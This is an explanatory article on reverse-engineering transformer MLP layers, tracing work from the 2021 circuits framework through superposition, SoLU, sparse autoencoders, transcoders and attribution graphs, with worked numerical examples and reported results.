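# Reverse-engineering the MLP layers of transformer language models

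## What the 2021 paper explained, and why MLP layers stopped it

Large language models such as GPT, Claude and Llama are transformers, neural networks that take text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and predict the next token. Training sets the network's billions of numbers, called weights, but leaves no record of what any of them is for. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to work this out, much as a programmer might turn a compiled program back into readable source code.

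In December 2021, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic reverse-engineered some very small transformers in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. They rewrote models of at most two layers in a form that a person can read. To do this, they removed the multilayer perceptron (MLP) layers, which hold most of the weights in an ordinary transformer. They called this omission a major weakness of the work.

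### The residual stream and the MLP layer

A transformer first turns each token into a vector of fixed length d, its embedding. The vector then goes through a stack of blocks. Each block has an attention layer, which moves information between token positions, and an MLP layer, which processes each token's vector separately. Each layer adds its output to the vector, so at any depth the vector is the sum of the original embedding and the outputs of all earlier layers. This running sum is called the residual stream. After the last block, an unembedding matrix, W_U, converts it into logits, one score for every token in the vocabulary. The higher a token's logit, the more probable the model makes it as the next token.

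In its plain form the MLP layer multiplies the residual stream vector x by a matrix W_I to get a longer vector, usually of length 4d. It applies a simple nonlinear function f to each coordinate, and a second matrix W_O brings the result back to length d:

MLP(x) = W_O f(W_I x)

The oldest common choice for f is ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero. GELU is a smoothed version of ReLU. A neuron is one coordinate of the hidden vector f(W_I x). Its row of W_I determines which inputs switch it on, and its column of W_O determines what it adds to the residual stream when it is on. The coordinates of the MLP output are not neurons.

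Most current models use a gated form instead, which Shazeer (2020), in *GLU Variants Improve Transformer*, tested at Google. Each neuron takes two linear readings of x, called the gate and the up value, and multiplies them:

neuron activation = σ(gate) × up

The formula for the whole layer is MLP(x) = W_down (σ(W_gate x) ⊙ W_up x), where σ is the nonlinear function and ⊙ multiplies two vectors coordinate by coordinate. In the SwiGLU variant, σ is SiLU, which multiplies a number by its own logistic sigmoid. With the same number of weights, Shazeer's SwiGLU model reached a log-perplexity (a measure of prediction error) of 1.636 on held-out text, compared with 1.677 for ReLU. He offered no explanation and credited "divine benevolence". According to *The Devil is in the Condition Numbers* (2026), SwiGLU has since become standard in open models, including Llama 3, DeepSeek-V2, Qwen 3 and Kimi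 K2.

Gating makes a neuron slightly harder to describe because its activation can be strongly negative, whereas a ReLU neuron is either off or positive. When a gated neuron is negative, it pushes the output in the opposite direction. Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, therefore count every gated neuron as two units, one for each sign.

### How much of the model this leaves out

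An attention layer has four weight matrices, for queries, keys, values and outputs. Each is d × d when combined across all the layer's heads (the parallel units that make up the layer), for a total of 4d² weights. The plain MLP layer has two matrices of size d × 4d, for a total of 8d² weights. The MLP layer therefore holds two thirds of the weights in a block, the figure that Elhage and colleagues cite.

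The MLP share is higher in newer models. A gated layer has three matrices, and Shazeer cut the hidden width by a third to keep the total at 8d². Meta's *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) lists a width of 4,096 and a hidden width of 14,336 for the 8-billion-parameter model, which is 3.5d rather than the 2.67d that Shazeer's ratio would give. Three matrices of that size have 176.2 million weights per block. Attention has shrunk to 41.9 million, because the 32 query heads share only 8 sets of keys and values. The MLP layer therefore has about 81% of the block's weights.

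Mixture-of-experts models, which have many alternative MLPs (experts) in each layer and run only a few of them on each token, have an even larger share of their weights in MLPs. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) lists 114.71 billion MLP weights out of 116.83 billion for the larger model, or 98%. However, each token uses only 4 of the 128 experts in a layer, so the MLP share of the weights used on a single token is closer to 70%.

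### Rewriting an attention-only model as a sum of paths

The 2021 paper's method is easiest to see in a model with no layers. The model embeds a token with a matrix W_E and immediately unembeds it with a matrix W_U, so its logits are W_U W_E applied to the token. That product is a table with one row and one column for each token in the vocabulary, and it can at most record which token tends to follow which ("Obama" after "Barack").

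Now add one attention layer. A head h does two separate jobs. It computes an attention pattern A^h, which sets how much each position draws on each earlier one, and it applies a fixed matrix W_OV^h to whatever it moves. Since the head adds its result to the residual stream, the model is a product of sums, and Elhage and colleagues simply multiply it out:

logits = W_U W_E + Σ_h A^h ⊗ (W_U W_OV^h W_E)

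The symbol ⊗ means that A^h acts across positions while the bracket acts on each token's vector. Every term is a complete path from input tokens to output scores, and the terms add up exactly to the model's output. Each bracket is again a table with a row and a column for every token. With a vocabulary of about 50,000, the table has about 2.5 billion entries, which is too many for anyone to take in at once, but anyone can look up a single entry and know what it means.

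The tables showed that one-layer models mostly learn patterns the paper calls skip-trigrams, in which an earlier token and the present one together raise the score of a third. Because a head stores where to look and what to copy in separate tables, it makes predictable mistakes. For example, a head that has learned "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay" must also favour "keep … in bay". In two-layer models, the same algebra revealed induction heads, which find an earlier occurrence of the present token and copy whatever came after it. They rely on a head in the first layer that passes information one position forward.

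Attention is not linear, because a softmax function turns raw attention scores into the pattern A^h. Elhage and colleagues therefore ran the model once, recorded the patterns and held them fixed, which makes the logits a linear function of the tokens. The raw scores behind each pattern have their own path expansion, so the patterns can be analyzed too.

### Why a nonlinearity blocks the expansion

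Multiplying out works only if a layer's response to a sum of inputs equals the sum of its responses to each input. An MLP layer does not meet this condition. Suppose a ReLU neuron receives +1 from the token's own embedding and −1 from an attention head. The neuron computes ReLU(1 + (−1)) = 0, but expanding it into separate paths would give ReLU(1) + ReLU(−1) = 1. The expansion fails because the effect of each path depends on the input from the other.

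In a gated layer, two paths that each produce zero activation alone can also produce a nonzero activation together. Suppose one path supplies a gate of 1 and an up value of 0, while another supplies a gate of 0 and an up value of 1. With SiLU, each path alone produces an activation of zero, but together they produce about 0.73, all of it from the interaction.

The freezing trick also makes an MLP layer linear for a particular prompt, if an analyst holds each neuron's nonlinearity at the value it took on that prompt. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses a version of this to trace which neurons affected an output. But the resulting account holds only for that prompt, and it takes as given that those neurons were on, without explaining why. A table of token pairs answers the corresponding question for attention in a small model, but answering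 it for an MLP layer requires analyzing the neurons.

*Softmax Linear Units* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022), Anthropic's follow-up the next year, explains the same problem in more general terms. It compares weights to the lines of a compiled program and activations to its variables. To understand a line, you have to know what its variables stand for. The 2021 paper avoided this problem in attention-only models by rewriting their equations without intermediate activations, which can't be done for MLP layers.

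### What the paper could still say about neurons

An appendix to the 2021 paper takes the algebra as far as it will go. In a one-layer transformer with an MLP, everything up to the nonlinearity is still a sum of paths, so the input to the neurons expands just as the logits did:

neuron inputs = W_I W_E + Σ_h A^h ⊗ (W_I W_OV^h W_E)

The first term shows how strongly each possible current token excites or inhibits each neuron. The remaining terms show the same for the tokens that each head attends to. After the nonlinearity, each neuron has a linear effect on every output score, given by the product W_U W_O. This holds for the last MLP layer of a transformer of any depth (Elhage and colleagues leave aside layer normalisation, which rescales the vector). In earlier layers, the analyst also has to work out how one MLP layer affects the next.

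So for a one-layer model there are full lists of what activates each neuron and what the neuron does. Both lists are useful only if the neuron stands for something. If legal phrases, Korean surnames and closing brackets all activate a neuron, and it raises the scores of an equally mixed set of words, the lists describe it completely, but a reader still can't tell from them what the model is doing when the neuron fires.

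Elhage and colleagues had some reason to hope that neurons would be interpretable. There are four times as many neurons as residual stream dimensions, and information can bypass them, so nothing obvious forces a neuron to serve several functions. But they had only "limited success" in finding neurons they could interpret. Those they found were about 5% of the way through the model and often responded to clusters of short phrases with similar meanings. They acknowledged that this also limited their other results. Attention heads constantly exchange information with MLP layers, so the fraction of parameters that one can understand without MLPs is smaller than the one third that attention holds. In February 2023 Chris Olah, who led the project, added a comment calling the lack of progress on MLP layers the paper's biggest weakness.

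### Privileged bases, polysemantic neurons and superposition

Neurons were a reasonable place to look because the hidden layer of an MLP has a privileged basis, a set of coordinates that the architecture singles out. The residual stream has none. If it were rotated, and every matrix that reads from it applied the reverse rotation, the model would behave exactly as before, so the stream's individual coordinates have no particular meaning. In the hidden layer, rotation changes the result. ReLU turns the vector (1, −1) into (1, 0), but rotating the vector counterclockwise by 45 degrees, applying ReLU, and rotating back gives (1, −1). The nonlinearity acts along particular axes, which somewhat favors aligning the model's features (the properties of the input that it represents) with those axes.

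Arora and colleagues looked for the smallest sets of units that account for how Llama 3.1 8B makes verbs agree with their subjects. Sets of neurons were about 100 times smaller than sets of MLP output coordinates, which, unlike neurons, have no privileged basis. The researchers attribute the gap to this difference, though this is a hypothesis. Even if they are right, a small set of neurons can do a job without each neuron having one clear meaning.

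Despite this incentive, many neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated features. The *Softmax Linear Units* paper gives the example of a neuron in a vision model that responds to cat heads, the fronts of cars, and paws, and reports that polysemanticity is especially severe in language models. The essay *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* notes that Geoffrey Hinton was discussing its possible causes in the early 1980s.

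The Anthropic researchers favour superposition as the explanation. This is the hypothesis that a layer represents more features than it has neurons by giving them overlapping directions. For example, a model can place three features in a two-dimensional space, at 120 degrees to one another. When one feature is active with strength 1, a reading along either of the other two directions gives −0.5, which a ReLU removes, so the model recovers all three features exactly from two numbers. When two are active at once, each reads 0.5 instead of 1, and the model makes an error. If features are sparse, meaning that each is absent from most inputs, these errors are rare and the extra feature is worth having.

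Superposition is a theory of why the polysemanticity that researchers observe happens, but polysemanticity can also occur without superposition. In a layer of two neurons, for example, two perpendicular features could lie at 45 degrees to the neuron axes. Both neurons would then respond to both features, but a rotation would align each feature with its own axis. Under superposition, no rotation can do this for every feature, because there are more features than axes.

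In mid-2022, *Softmax Linear Units* acknowledged that there was little evidence for the hypothesis, and that many people held it because it seemed more plausible than the alternatives. A few months later, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, trained tiny networks to represent five features in two dimensions. When the features were dense, the network kept only the two most important. When they were sparse, it stored more features despite the interference between them. These results show that networks can do this and when doing so helps, but not how much of the polysemanticity in a large language model has this cause. Olah's 2023 comment also lists rival explanations.

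### What a solution would have to deliver

The 2021 paper proposed studying MLP layers as earlier researchers had studied vision models, by finding out what the neurons represent and how the model computes and uses them. Any solution needs units that a person can interpret, whether or not they are neurons, and an account of how each unit connects to the rest of the model. A label such as "fires on legal text" describes when a unit is active, but not how earlier parts of the model activate it or how it affects later parts.

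An explanation also has to cover the whole layer, because researchers can understand a handful of clear cases and still understand almost nothing of what the layer does. Llama 3.1 8B has 32 MLP layers of 14,336 neurons each, or 458,752 neurons in all, and if superposition is right, it has even more features. In his comment, Olah could cite only one paper that had identified a single interpretable neuron, which deals with the word "an".

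Researchers have since tried to train models whose features align with individual neurons (using the SoLU activation function), to extract more directions from a trained model's layer than the layer has neurons (sparse autoencoders), and to train a more readable substitute for the whole layer (transcoders). Unlike neurons, the units learned by sparse autoencoders and transcoders are not part of the original model, so researchers have to check that these units correspond to anything the MLP layer computes.

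## Looking for interpretable units in the hidden layer: neurons, SoLU and sparse autoencoders

Neurons were the first candidates for interpretable units. In *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020) treated each neuron as a memory cell whose input weights detect a pattern in the text and whose output weights promote the tokens that tend to follow it. Graduate students looked at the 25 passages that most strongly activated each of 160 neurons. They found at least one pattern for every neuron, and 3.6 on average.

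In *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (2023), Bills, Cammarata and colleagues at OpenAI had GPT-4 write and score a description of each of the 307,200 neurons in GPT-2 XL. Only about 0.3% of the descriptions (over 1,000) accounted for most of their neuron's strongest activity. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) found high error rates even among the descriptions in which GPT-4 was most confident.

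*Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues, 2024) compared five GPT-2 models that differed only in their random starting weights. In GPT-2 medium, 1,253 of 98,304 neurons had close counterparts in the other models. These neurons usually had a clear interpretation, such as "the previous token contains a comma".

So clear neurons exist, but they are a small minority, and studying them reveals little about the rest of the layer.

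### SoLU, an activation function that makes neurons compete

In 2022 Elhage and colleagues tried to make clear neurons more common by changing the activation function. GELU, the usual activation function at the time, handles each neuron separately and roughly multiplies its input by a sigmoid of that input. They replaced the sigmoid with a softmax, which exponentiates all the coordinates of a vector and divides them by their total. If u = W_I x is the vector of inputs to the neurons, the softmax linear unit (SoLU) is

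SoLU(u) = u · softmax(u)

with the multiplication done coordinate by coordinate. Large inputs now suppress small ones, so (4, 1, 4, 1) becomes about (2, 0, 2, 0). A feature with a neuron to itself, such as (4, 0, 0, 0), passes through almost unchanged. A feature spread over several neurons shrinks: (1, −1, 1, −1) becomes about (0.44, −0.06, 0.44, −0.06). This gives the model a reason to put each important feature on its own neuron.

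Used alone, SoLU seemed to make neurons much easier to interpret, but the models performed like ordinary ones 30–50% smaller, and the loss in performance was greater in larger models. The researchers then followed SoLU with a LayerNorm, which subtracts the mean of the vector's coordinates and divides by their standard deviation. With this change, the SoLU model performed like an ordinary model within 5% of its own size, at every size from 1 layer to 64 layers (about 50 billion parameters).

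Unfortunately, LayerNorm also restores features spread across several neurons. The SoLU output (0.44, −0.06, 0.44, −0.06) has a mean of 0.19 and a standard deviation of 0.25, so LayerNorm turns it back into (1, −1, 1, −1), the vector that went into SoLU. After SoLU, the largest coordinate of the single-neuron feature (4, 0, 0, 0) is more than eight times that of the spread-out one, but LayerNorm reduces the ratio to 1.7.

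Dropping the division in the softmax, which leaves u · exp(u), would not change the model's predictions, because LayerNorm removes the overall scale of its input. The division changes only the activations before LayerNorm, which are the ones Elhage and colleagues interpreted. The model's performance recovered once it could spread features over neurons again, which they saw as circumstantial evidence for superposition.

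### Testing the SoLU neurons

To test whether the neurons had become easier to interpret, several of the authors judged 660 of them without knowing which model each came from. They spent one to two minutes on each neuron, reading about 20 passages that strongly activated it, and marked it interpretable if a single rule explained at least 80% of its strongest activations. In models of 1 to 40 layers, about 35% of ordinary neurons and 60% of SoLU neurons met this standard. In the 64-layer model, the figures were 33% and 42%.

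Elhage and colleagues did not know why the gain shrank. They suggested that neurons in a larger model may represent more sophisticated concepts, which take longer than two minutes to recognize. A 16-layer model with the extra LayerNorm but no SoLU scored about halfway between the other two, so competition between neurons may not explain all of the improvement.

The clearer neurons showed a rough division of labor by depth:

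- Early neurons often assemble tokens into words or distinguish their meanings. One responds to "ing" at the end of "Trending", and three others respond to "die" in German, Dutch and Afrikaans respectively.
- Middle neurons represent more abstract properties. One is active on numbers only when they count people.
- Late neurons often turn a word back into tokens. One is active on "st" and promotes "rag", which helps the model write "stragglers".

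In a one-layer SoLU model, the researchers could also check their interpretation of a neuron against its effect on the output. One neuron was active on base64, which encodes data as strings of letters and digits. As expected, its output weights promoted fragments of mixed-case text and suppressed common English words.

However, LayerNorm made even the clear neurons less clear. One author examined a neuron that seemed to respond to "left" and "right", especially in descriptions of body parts, and sorted about a thousand examples by whether they fitted this pattern. When the neuron was only weakly active, unrelated examples were much more common after LayerNorm than before it. The check was informal and not blinded, but the result is what we would expect if other features were passing through as small activations.

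This also weakens the blinded test. In a note added after publication, Elhage and colleagues wrote that they had become more pessimistic about judging neurons by their strongest activations. A neuron can have one meaning when it is highly active and several when it is not, and SoLU specifically encourages large activations to have a clear meaning. The rise from 35% to 60% is therefore good evidence that SoLU made strong activations easier to interpret, but weak evidence that the neurons had one meaning overall.

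### Why sparse activity was not enough

By October 2023 the Anthropic group had given up on preventing polysemanticity through the design of language models. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) reports that the group had even trained models in which only one neuron could be active at a time. This rules out superposition, but the neurons still had several meanings.

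They explain why using a model with a single neuron that is either on or off. Four equally common features, A, B, C and D, each determine a different next token. The training loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model assigns to the correct token.

- If the neuron is on only for A, the model predicts A's token perfectly and otherwise has to guess among three. Its average loss is ¾ ln 3, or about 0.82.
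- If the neuron is on for both A and B, the model always has to guess between two tokens. Its average loss is ln 2, or about 0.69.

A neuron with two meanings gives better predictions than a neuron with one, so training favors it. Bricken and colleagues concluded that changing the architecture could not produce a language model whose neurons each have only one meaning.

Later designs have had similar problems. In *Explicit Fuzzy Logic in the Feed-Forward Layer* (2026), each unit combines two readings of its input with a logical AND or AND-NOT. This makes the logical rule visible, but most of the readings are still polysemantic. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) cites SoLU's difficulties as a reason to constrain the whole network, for example by training it with few nonzero weights.

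### Sparsely gated linear neurons

A more promising heir to SoLU aims to simplify what the layer does with its neurons and does not require each one to have a single meaning. Schug (2026), in *Sparsely gated tiny linear experts*, replaces the MLP layer with a large pool of neurons that have no activation function. For each token, a gating network scores the neurons and selects a few of them (eight in each of 16 parallel groups in the main experiments). The layer's output is

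Σ g_i (w_i^in · x) w_i^out

where the sum runs over the selected neurons and g_i is the score of neuron i. Schug calls the design sgatlin, for sparsely gated linear neurons.

Once the scores are fixed, the layer is linear. If the attention patterns and normalization are also fixed, the whole model up to the final softmax is linear apart from a constant term, much like the attention-only models of 2021. The scores still need explaining, as attention patterns do.

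The design does not seem to hurt performance. Schug compared it with ordinary and gated MLP layers and two mixture-of-experts designs, giving each the same amount of computation, in models of up to 4 billion parameters. Sgatlin matched or improved on their predictions. Giving its neurons an activation function made it worse, raising perplexity from 18.2 to between 20.6 and 21.1. But equal computation does not mean equal training time, since current chips run dense layers more efficiently.

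The evidence on interpretability comes from a four-layer model that Schug trained on simple children's stories. The sets of neurons that the model selected for "dog" resembled those for other animals. Schug then tested factual recall with prompts such as "The turtle was", which the model should complete with "slow". Schug replaced the model's scores for one noun with its scores for another, and measured how far the prediction moved toward the second noun's adjective. The effect was moderate, and stronger at the noun than at "was", which suggests that the model retrieves the fact as soon as it reads the noun. Schug notes that the embeddings may also store facts this simple. The study shows that the selected circuits affect the model's predictions, but it does not test whether individual neurons in them have clear meanings, or whether the analysis works in a large model.

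### Sparse autoencoders

Having given up on changing the architecture, Bricken and colleagues looked for new directions in the hidden layer of an ordinary trained model. They chose about the simplest model that the 2021 method could not handle, a one-layer transformer with 512 ReLU neurons in its MLP layer. They collected 8 billion samples of the hidden vector h, the list of all 512 neuron activations, and trained a sparse autoencoder (SAE) to rebuild h from a few active features:

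h ≈ b + Σ a_i d_i

Here d_i is the direction of feature i in the space of neuron activations, a_i is the feature's strength on the present token, and b is a constant vector. The SAE computes each strength with a single linear reading and a ReLU:

a_i = ReLU(e_i · (h − b) + c_i)

Training adjusts the directions d_i, the readings e_i and the constants to minimize the squared error of the reconstruction plus a penalty proportional to the sum of the a_i. The penalty is essential because, with more features than neurons, infinitely many combinations of directions add up to the same h, and the penalty favors those that use few features. The three directions at 120 degrees in a two-dimensional space, from the earlier example of superposition, form a small dictionary of this kind.

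More powerful algorithms for this problem exist, but the researchers worried that these algorithms might find features the model itself could not extract. An SAE has nearly the same form as an MLP layer, so its ability to extract features should be similar.

The dictionaries ranged from 512 features (one per neuron) to 131,072 (256 per neuron). Most of the analysis used one with 4,096 features. The researchers set aside 168 features that were never active in a large sample of text and 292 that were active extremely rarely.

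### How the features compared with neurons

One neuron in the model responds to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. The SAE features are often much more specific. Arabic script makes up only 0.13% of the training tokens, but 81% of the tokens on which one feature is active and 98% of those on which it is highly active. The most similar neuron responds to a mixture of non-English languages. The feature's direction has components of at least 0.1 on 27 neurons.

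The researchers also found that setting the feature to zero made the model worse at predicting Arabic text. This is good evidence that the model uses the feature, because the SAE was trained only on the hidden activations, not on their effect on the output.

Bricken and colleagues chose that example because it was easy to check. To assess typical features, one of them rated 162 features and neurons without knowing which were which. The rater saw examples from the whole range of activation, which avoided the weakness of the SoLU test. The median score for neurons was 0, meaning the rater could not form any hypothesis. The median for features was 12, and scores above 8 counted as quite interpretable. In another test, the language model Claude used a description of each unit to judge whether the unit would promote a given token. It was right 74% of the time for features and 58% for neurons,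 compared with 50% for guessing.

Bricken and colleagues said the question they were "least able to answer" was whether the features covered the whole layer. When they replaced the neuron activations with the SAE's reconstruction, the model kept 79% of the improvement in prediction that the MLP layer provides. The largest dictionary raised this to 94.5%. But the remaining few percent may depend on a very large number of rare features, and a feature can help reconstruct h without being fully interpretable.

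The number of features also depends partly on the chosen dictionary size. The smallest dictionary had one base64 feature, and the one with 4,096 features had three: one mainly for letters, one mainly for digits and one for base64 that encodes ordinary text. Larger dictionaries split base64 further. The researchers think a feature in a small dictionary may summarize a group of closely related features. If so, there may be no single correct list of features.

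Huben, Cunningham and colleagues (2024) developed the same approach in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, which Bricken and colleagues describe as a parallel investigation.

The advantage of SAEs over neurons is less clear in larger models. *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (Ye, Suzuki and colleagues, 2025) compared neurons with publicly available SAEs trained on MLP outputs instead of hidden activations. One test measured how well a language model could predict a unit's activity from a short description. In the middle layer of Google's Gemma 2 2B, SAE features scored 0.78 and neurons 0.71, while neurons in a network with random weights scored 0.68.

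Counting only the ten most active neurons on each token raised the neurons' score to 0.77, which suggests that much of the SAE's advantage on this test comes from having few active units. But those ten neurons reproduced only 16% of the variation in the layer's output, compared with 70% for the SAE. Neurons can therefore account for the whole output only if they are less sparse than SAE features.

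Ye and colleagues also had one annotator examine 50 units of each kind without knowing their source. The annotator found a clear pattern in 15 SAE features and 14 neurons, but saw only the ten passages that activated each unit most, the kind of evidence that the SoLU researchers had come to distrust. The result shows that neurons are a serious baseline, but it does not overturn the ratings by Bricken and colleagues, which also covered weak activations.

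### What an SAE leaves unexplained

Even a perfect SAE would not explain how the layer computes its features. It describes the hidden vector after the nonlinearity has acted. In a one-layer model, the path from a feature to the output is simple, since multiplying d_i by W_O and then W_U gives the feature's approximate effect on every token's score. The path from the input to the feature is much harder to follow. Leaving out the MLP layer's own constants, the feature's strength is

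a_i = ReLU(e_i · (ReLU(W_I x) − b) + c_i)

The inner ReLU acts on each of the 512 neurons separately, and the feature's activation is computed from the results. The 2021 algebra gives a table of how strongly each token excites a neuron, but there is no such table for a feature, because the ReLU has already combined the contributions of different tokens nonlinearly. An analyst can collect the texts on which the Arabic feature is active and measure its effect on the output. But to explain how the weights in W_I produce the feature, the analyst has to work through the same polysemantic neurons that Bricken and colleagues set out to avoid.

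## Replacing the layer with a sparse one: transcoders and circuit tracing

To follow features through an MLP layer, an analyst can train one SAE on the layer's input and another on its output, then measure how each input feature affects each output feature. But these measurements hold only for the input they were made on. The neurons in between are nonlinear, so how much a feature changes a neuron's activation depends on the neuron's other inputs, and the strength of a connection can change from one token to the next.

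*Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda, 2024) gives the example of a Polish surname feature that activates a later feature on one input. An experiment on that input can't show whether English surnames would also activate the later feature, or whether Polish surnames always do. Averaging over many inputs gives a more general figure, but it doesn't show how much the connection matters on any one input.

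### Transcoders

A transcoder gets around the neurons by replacing them. It is a wide, sparsely active layer that learns to predict the MLP layer's output from its input x:

a = ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc)

TC(x) = W_dec a + b_dec

Each feature i has an encoder direction e_i (a row of W_enc), which determines how strongly it responds to x, and a decoder direction d_i (a column of W_dec), which it adds to the output in proportion to its activation a_i. Training minimizes

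‖MLP(x) − TC(x)‖² + λ Σ a_i

The loss combines reconstruction error with a sparsity penalty weighted by λ, as with an SAE, except that an SAE's target is its own input.

Ge, Zhu and colleagues argue in *Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs* (2024) that the transcoder's own ReLU does not bring back the original problem, because the sparsity penalty makes the transcoder's units interpretable. Each ReLU then determines whether one meaningful feature is on, whereas in the MLP layer it acts on a polysemantic neuron.

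The main gain is a simple formula for how features affect one another. Take a feature j in the transcoder of a later layer. Before the ReLU, its value is e_j · x plus a constant. Because the residual stream x is a sum, e_j · x is one too, with one term for each earlier layer. Replacing an earlier MLP layer with its transcoder splits that layer's term into one term per feature:

contribution of i to j = a_i (d_i · e_j)

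The activation a_i depends on the text, but the dot product depends only on the transcoders' weights. If a_i is 3 and the dot product is 0.5, feature i contributes 1.5 to feature j. On another token, where a_i is 1, it contributes 0.5. Feature j still stays off on the first token if its other inputs add up to −2, because the total is then −0.5 and the ReLU turns it into zero. But the contributions add up exactly before the ReLU, as the paths did in the attention-only models of 2021.

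The formula extends to features at different token positions if the analyst holds the attention pattern fixed. The contribution through a head with matrix W_OV and attention weight A is then A a_i (W_OV d_i · e_j). Dunefsky and colleagues also treat normalization as multiplication by a constant that they measure on the input.

Putting a token's embedding in place of a_i d_i gives the token's direct effect on feature j. An analyst can compute a table of these effects for the whole vocabulary from the weights alone. For one feature in the first layer of GPT-2 small, the highest-scoring tokens were "oglu", "owsky", "zyk", "chenko" and "kowski". These are fragments of surnames, mostly Polish, so the feature probably responds to such names. The 2021 paper's method could produce the same kind of table for a neuron, but most neurons had no clear meaning. SAE features were easier to interpret, but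 analysts had no such table for them.

### Tests on small models

In May 2024, Ge and colleagues used transcoders to trace several circuits in GPT-2 small. In one, opening brackets activate a feature for text inside square brackets, and closing brackets suppress it. A month later, Dunefsky and colleagues published the first full test of the method, on GPT-2 small (about 120 million parameters) and on Pythia models with 410 million and 1.4 billion parameters.

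Researchers replaced an MLP layer's output with that of a transcoder or an SAE and measured how much worse the model became at predicting text. With the same number of active features, transcoders did as well as SAEs or better, and the gap seemed to widen in the larger models. However, the researchers had tuned the learning rate on transcoders, which may have put the SAEs at a disadvantage.

They also rated 50 random features of each kind from one layer of Pythia-410M, without knowing which were which:

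| Rating | Transcoder | SAE |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretable | 41 | 38 |
| Possibly interpretable | 8 | 8 |
| Not interpretable | 1 | 4 |

With samples this small, the scores are about equal. A clearer difference is that 16 of the interpretable SAE features responded to a particular token regardless of context, compared with 6 of the transcoder features. The raters saw only the passages that activated each feature most, so the test has the same weakness as the SoLU test.

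A better way to check the formula is to use it to predict what a feature does before reading the text that activates it. Dunefsky and colleagues tried this on random features in the ninth layer of GPT-2 small, working from the features' connections. One feature received contributions from a semicolon feature at the current token and, at earlier tokens, from features that responded to years such as 1973, to surnames and to an opening bracket. The researchers guessed that it was active on semicolons in academic citations. When they read the text, its strongest examples included "(Poeck, 1969; Rinn, 1984)".

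Given "The war lasted from 1737 to 17", GPT-2 small predicts a number above 37, and its MLP layer 10 plays an important part in the prediction. Earlier researchers had studied this behavior through neurons. Dunefsky and colleagues then studied it with transcoders, using 100 prompts of this form, one for each two-digit year. The features that varied most across the prompts were active for years in a certain range and promoted the years that followed.

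To compare the transcoder's features with the layer's neurons, the researchers kept only the units whose activity varied most and set the rest to zero. With fewer than 24 units, the transcoder did better than the neurons. The 24th feature promoted all years about equally, and including it made performance fall sharply. The full transcoder did not match the original layer, but a handful of its features recovered most of the behavior, many fewer than the number of neurons needed to do the same.

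### Cross-layer transcoders and the replacement model

In March 2025 Anthropic extended the approach to every MLP layer of a model at once. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) describe the method in *Circuit Tracing* and test it mainly on an 18-layer research model. A companion paper applies it to Claude 3.5 Haiku, then Anthropic's lightweight production model.

They used a cross-layer transcoder (CLT). Each feature reads the residual stream at one layer, but it has a separate decoder for the MLP output of that layer and of every later one. The prediction for layer ℓ therefore combines features from all layers up to ℓ:

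ŷ_ℓ = Σ W_dec(k→ℓ) a_k, summed over layers k ≤ ℓ

The activation function is JumpReLU, which sets values below a threshold to zero and leaves the rest unchanged. Training minimizes the total error over all layers plus a sparsity penalty.

The extra decoders make the explanations shorter. Models often amplify the same information in layer after layer, and a separate transcoder for each layer has to represent every step. For the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", per-layer transcoders produced a chain of seven Copenhagen features, which the CLT reduced to features in layer 1. The shorter explanation is easier to read, although the original model may use the intermediate steps.

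The largest CLT for the 18-layer model had 10 million features, with an average of 88 active per token. Its average reconstruction error was about 11.5%. The largest CLT for Haiku had 30 million features, with 235 active per token and an error of 21.7%.

The replacement model is the original model with all its MLP layers swapped for the CLT. For the 18-layer model, the replacement's most likely next token matched the original's on 50% of the test prompts. Ameisen and colleagues had selected prompts that the original model completed correctly but with less than 80% confidence, so the 50% figure does not apply to ordinary text. Still, the result shows how much errors matter when each layer passes them to the next.

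As a baseline, the researchers kept only the more active neurons and set the others to zero. CLTs did better than per-layer transcoders on reconstruction error, sparsity and interpretability, and both did much better than the neurons. This fits Ye and colleagues' finding that a few neurons per token reproduce little of an MLP layer's output.

### From replacement model to attribution graph

A model that disagrees with the original half the time is a poor guide to why the original gave a particular answer. To study one prompt, Ameisen and colleagues therefore build a local replacement model:

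1. They run the original model on the prompt and record its attention patterns, normalization factors and MLP outputs.
2. They replace the MLP layers with the CLT and hold the attention patterns and normalization factors at their recorded values.
3. At each layer and token, they add the difference between the original MLP output and the CLT's prediction, as a constant called an error node.

The local replacement model now gives exactly the same output as the original on this prompt. The error nodes guarantee this match, so it is not evidence that the two models work in the same way. The replacement is useful because the features' activation functions are the only nonlinearities left, so the contribution formula applies throughout.

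The attribution graph shows these contributions. Its nodes are the input tokens, the active features, the error nodes and the likely next tokens. Each edge is the source's activation multiplied by a weight that sums all the linear paths to the target, both directly through the residual stream and through the fixed attention heads.

Even a short prompt can have millions of edges, so the next step is pruning. The algorithm ignores the signs of the edges and scales them so that those entering each node add up to 1. It then multiplies the shares along each path to the output and adds up the paths. For example, if feature P supplies 40% of the input to feature Q, and Q supplies 50% of the input to the output, P has an influence of 20% through that path. If M is the matrix of shares, the influence over paths of every length is

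M + M² + M³ + … = (I − M)⁻¹ − I

With the default settings, the algorithm keeps the nodes responsible for about 80% of the influence on the output. This removes about 90% of the nodes and about 99.8% of the edges.

Hundreds of nodes often still remain, and researchers group related features by hand into "supernodes", partly because the features can be too specific. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during" and found no feature that was active on all of them. The grouping depends on the prompt. When the 18-layer model completes "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG", three features respond to "Digital" in different cases and contexts. The researchers treat them as one because all that matters here is that the word starts with D.

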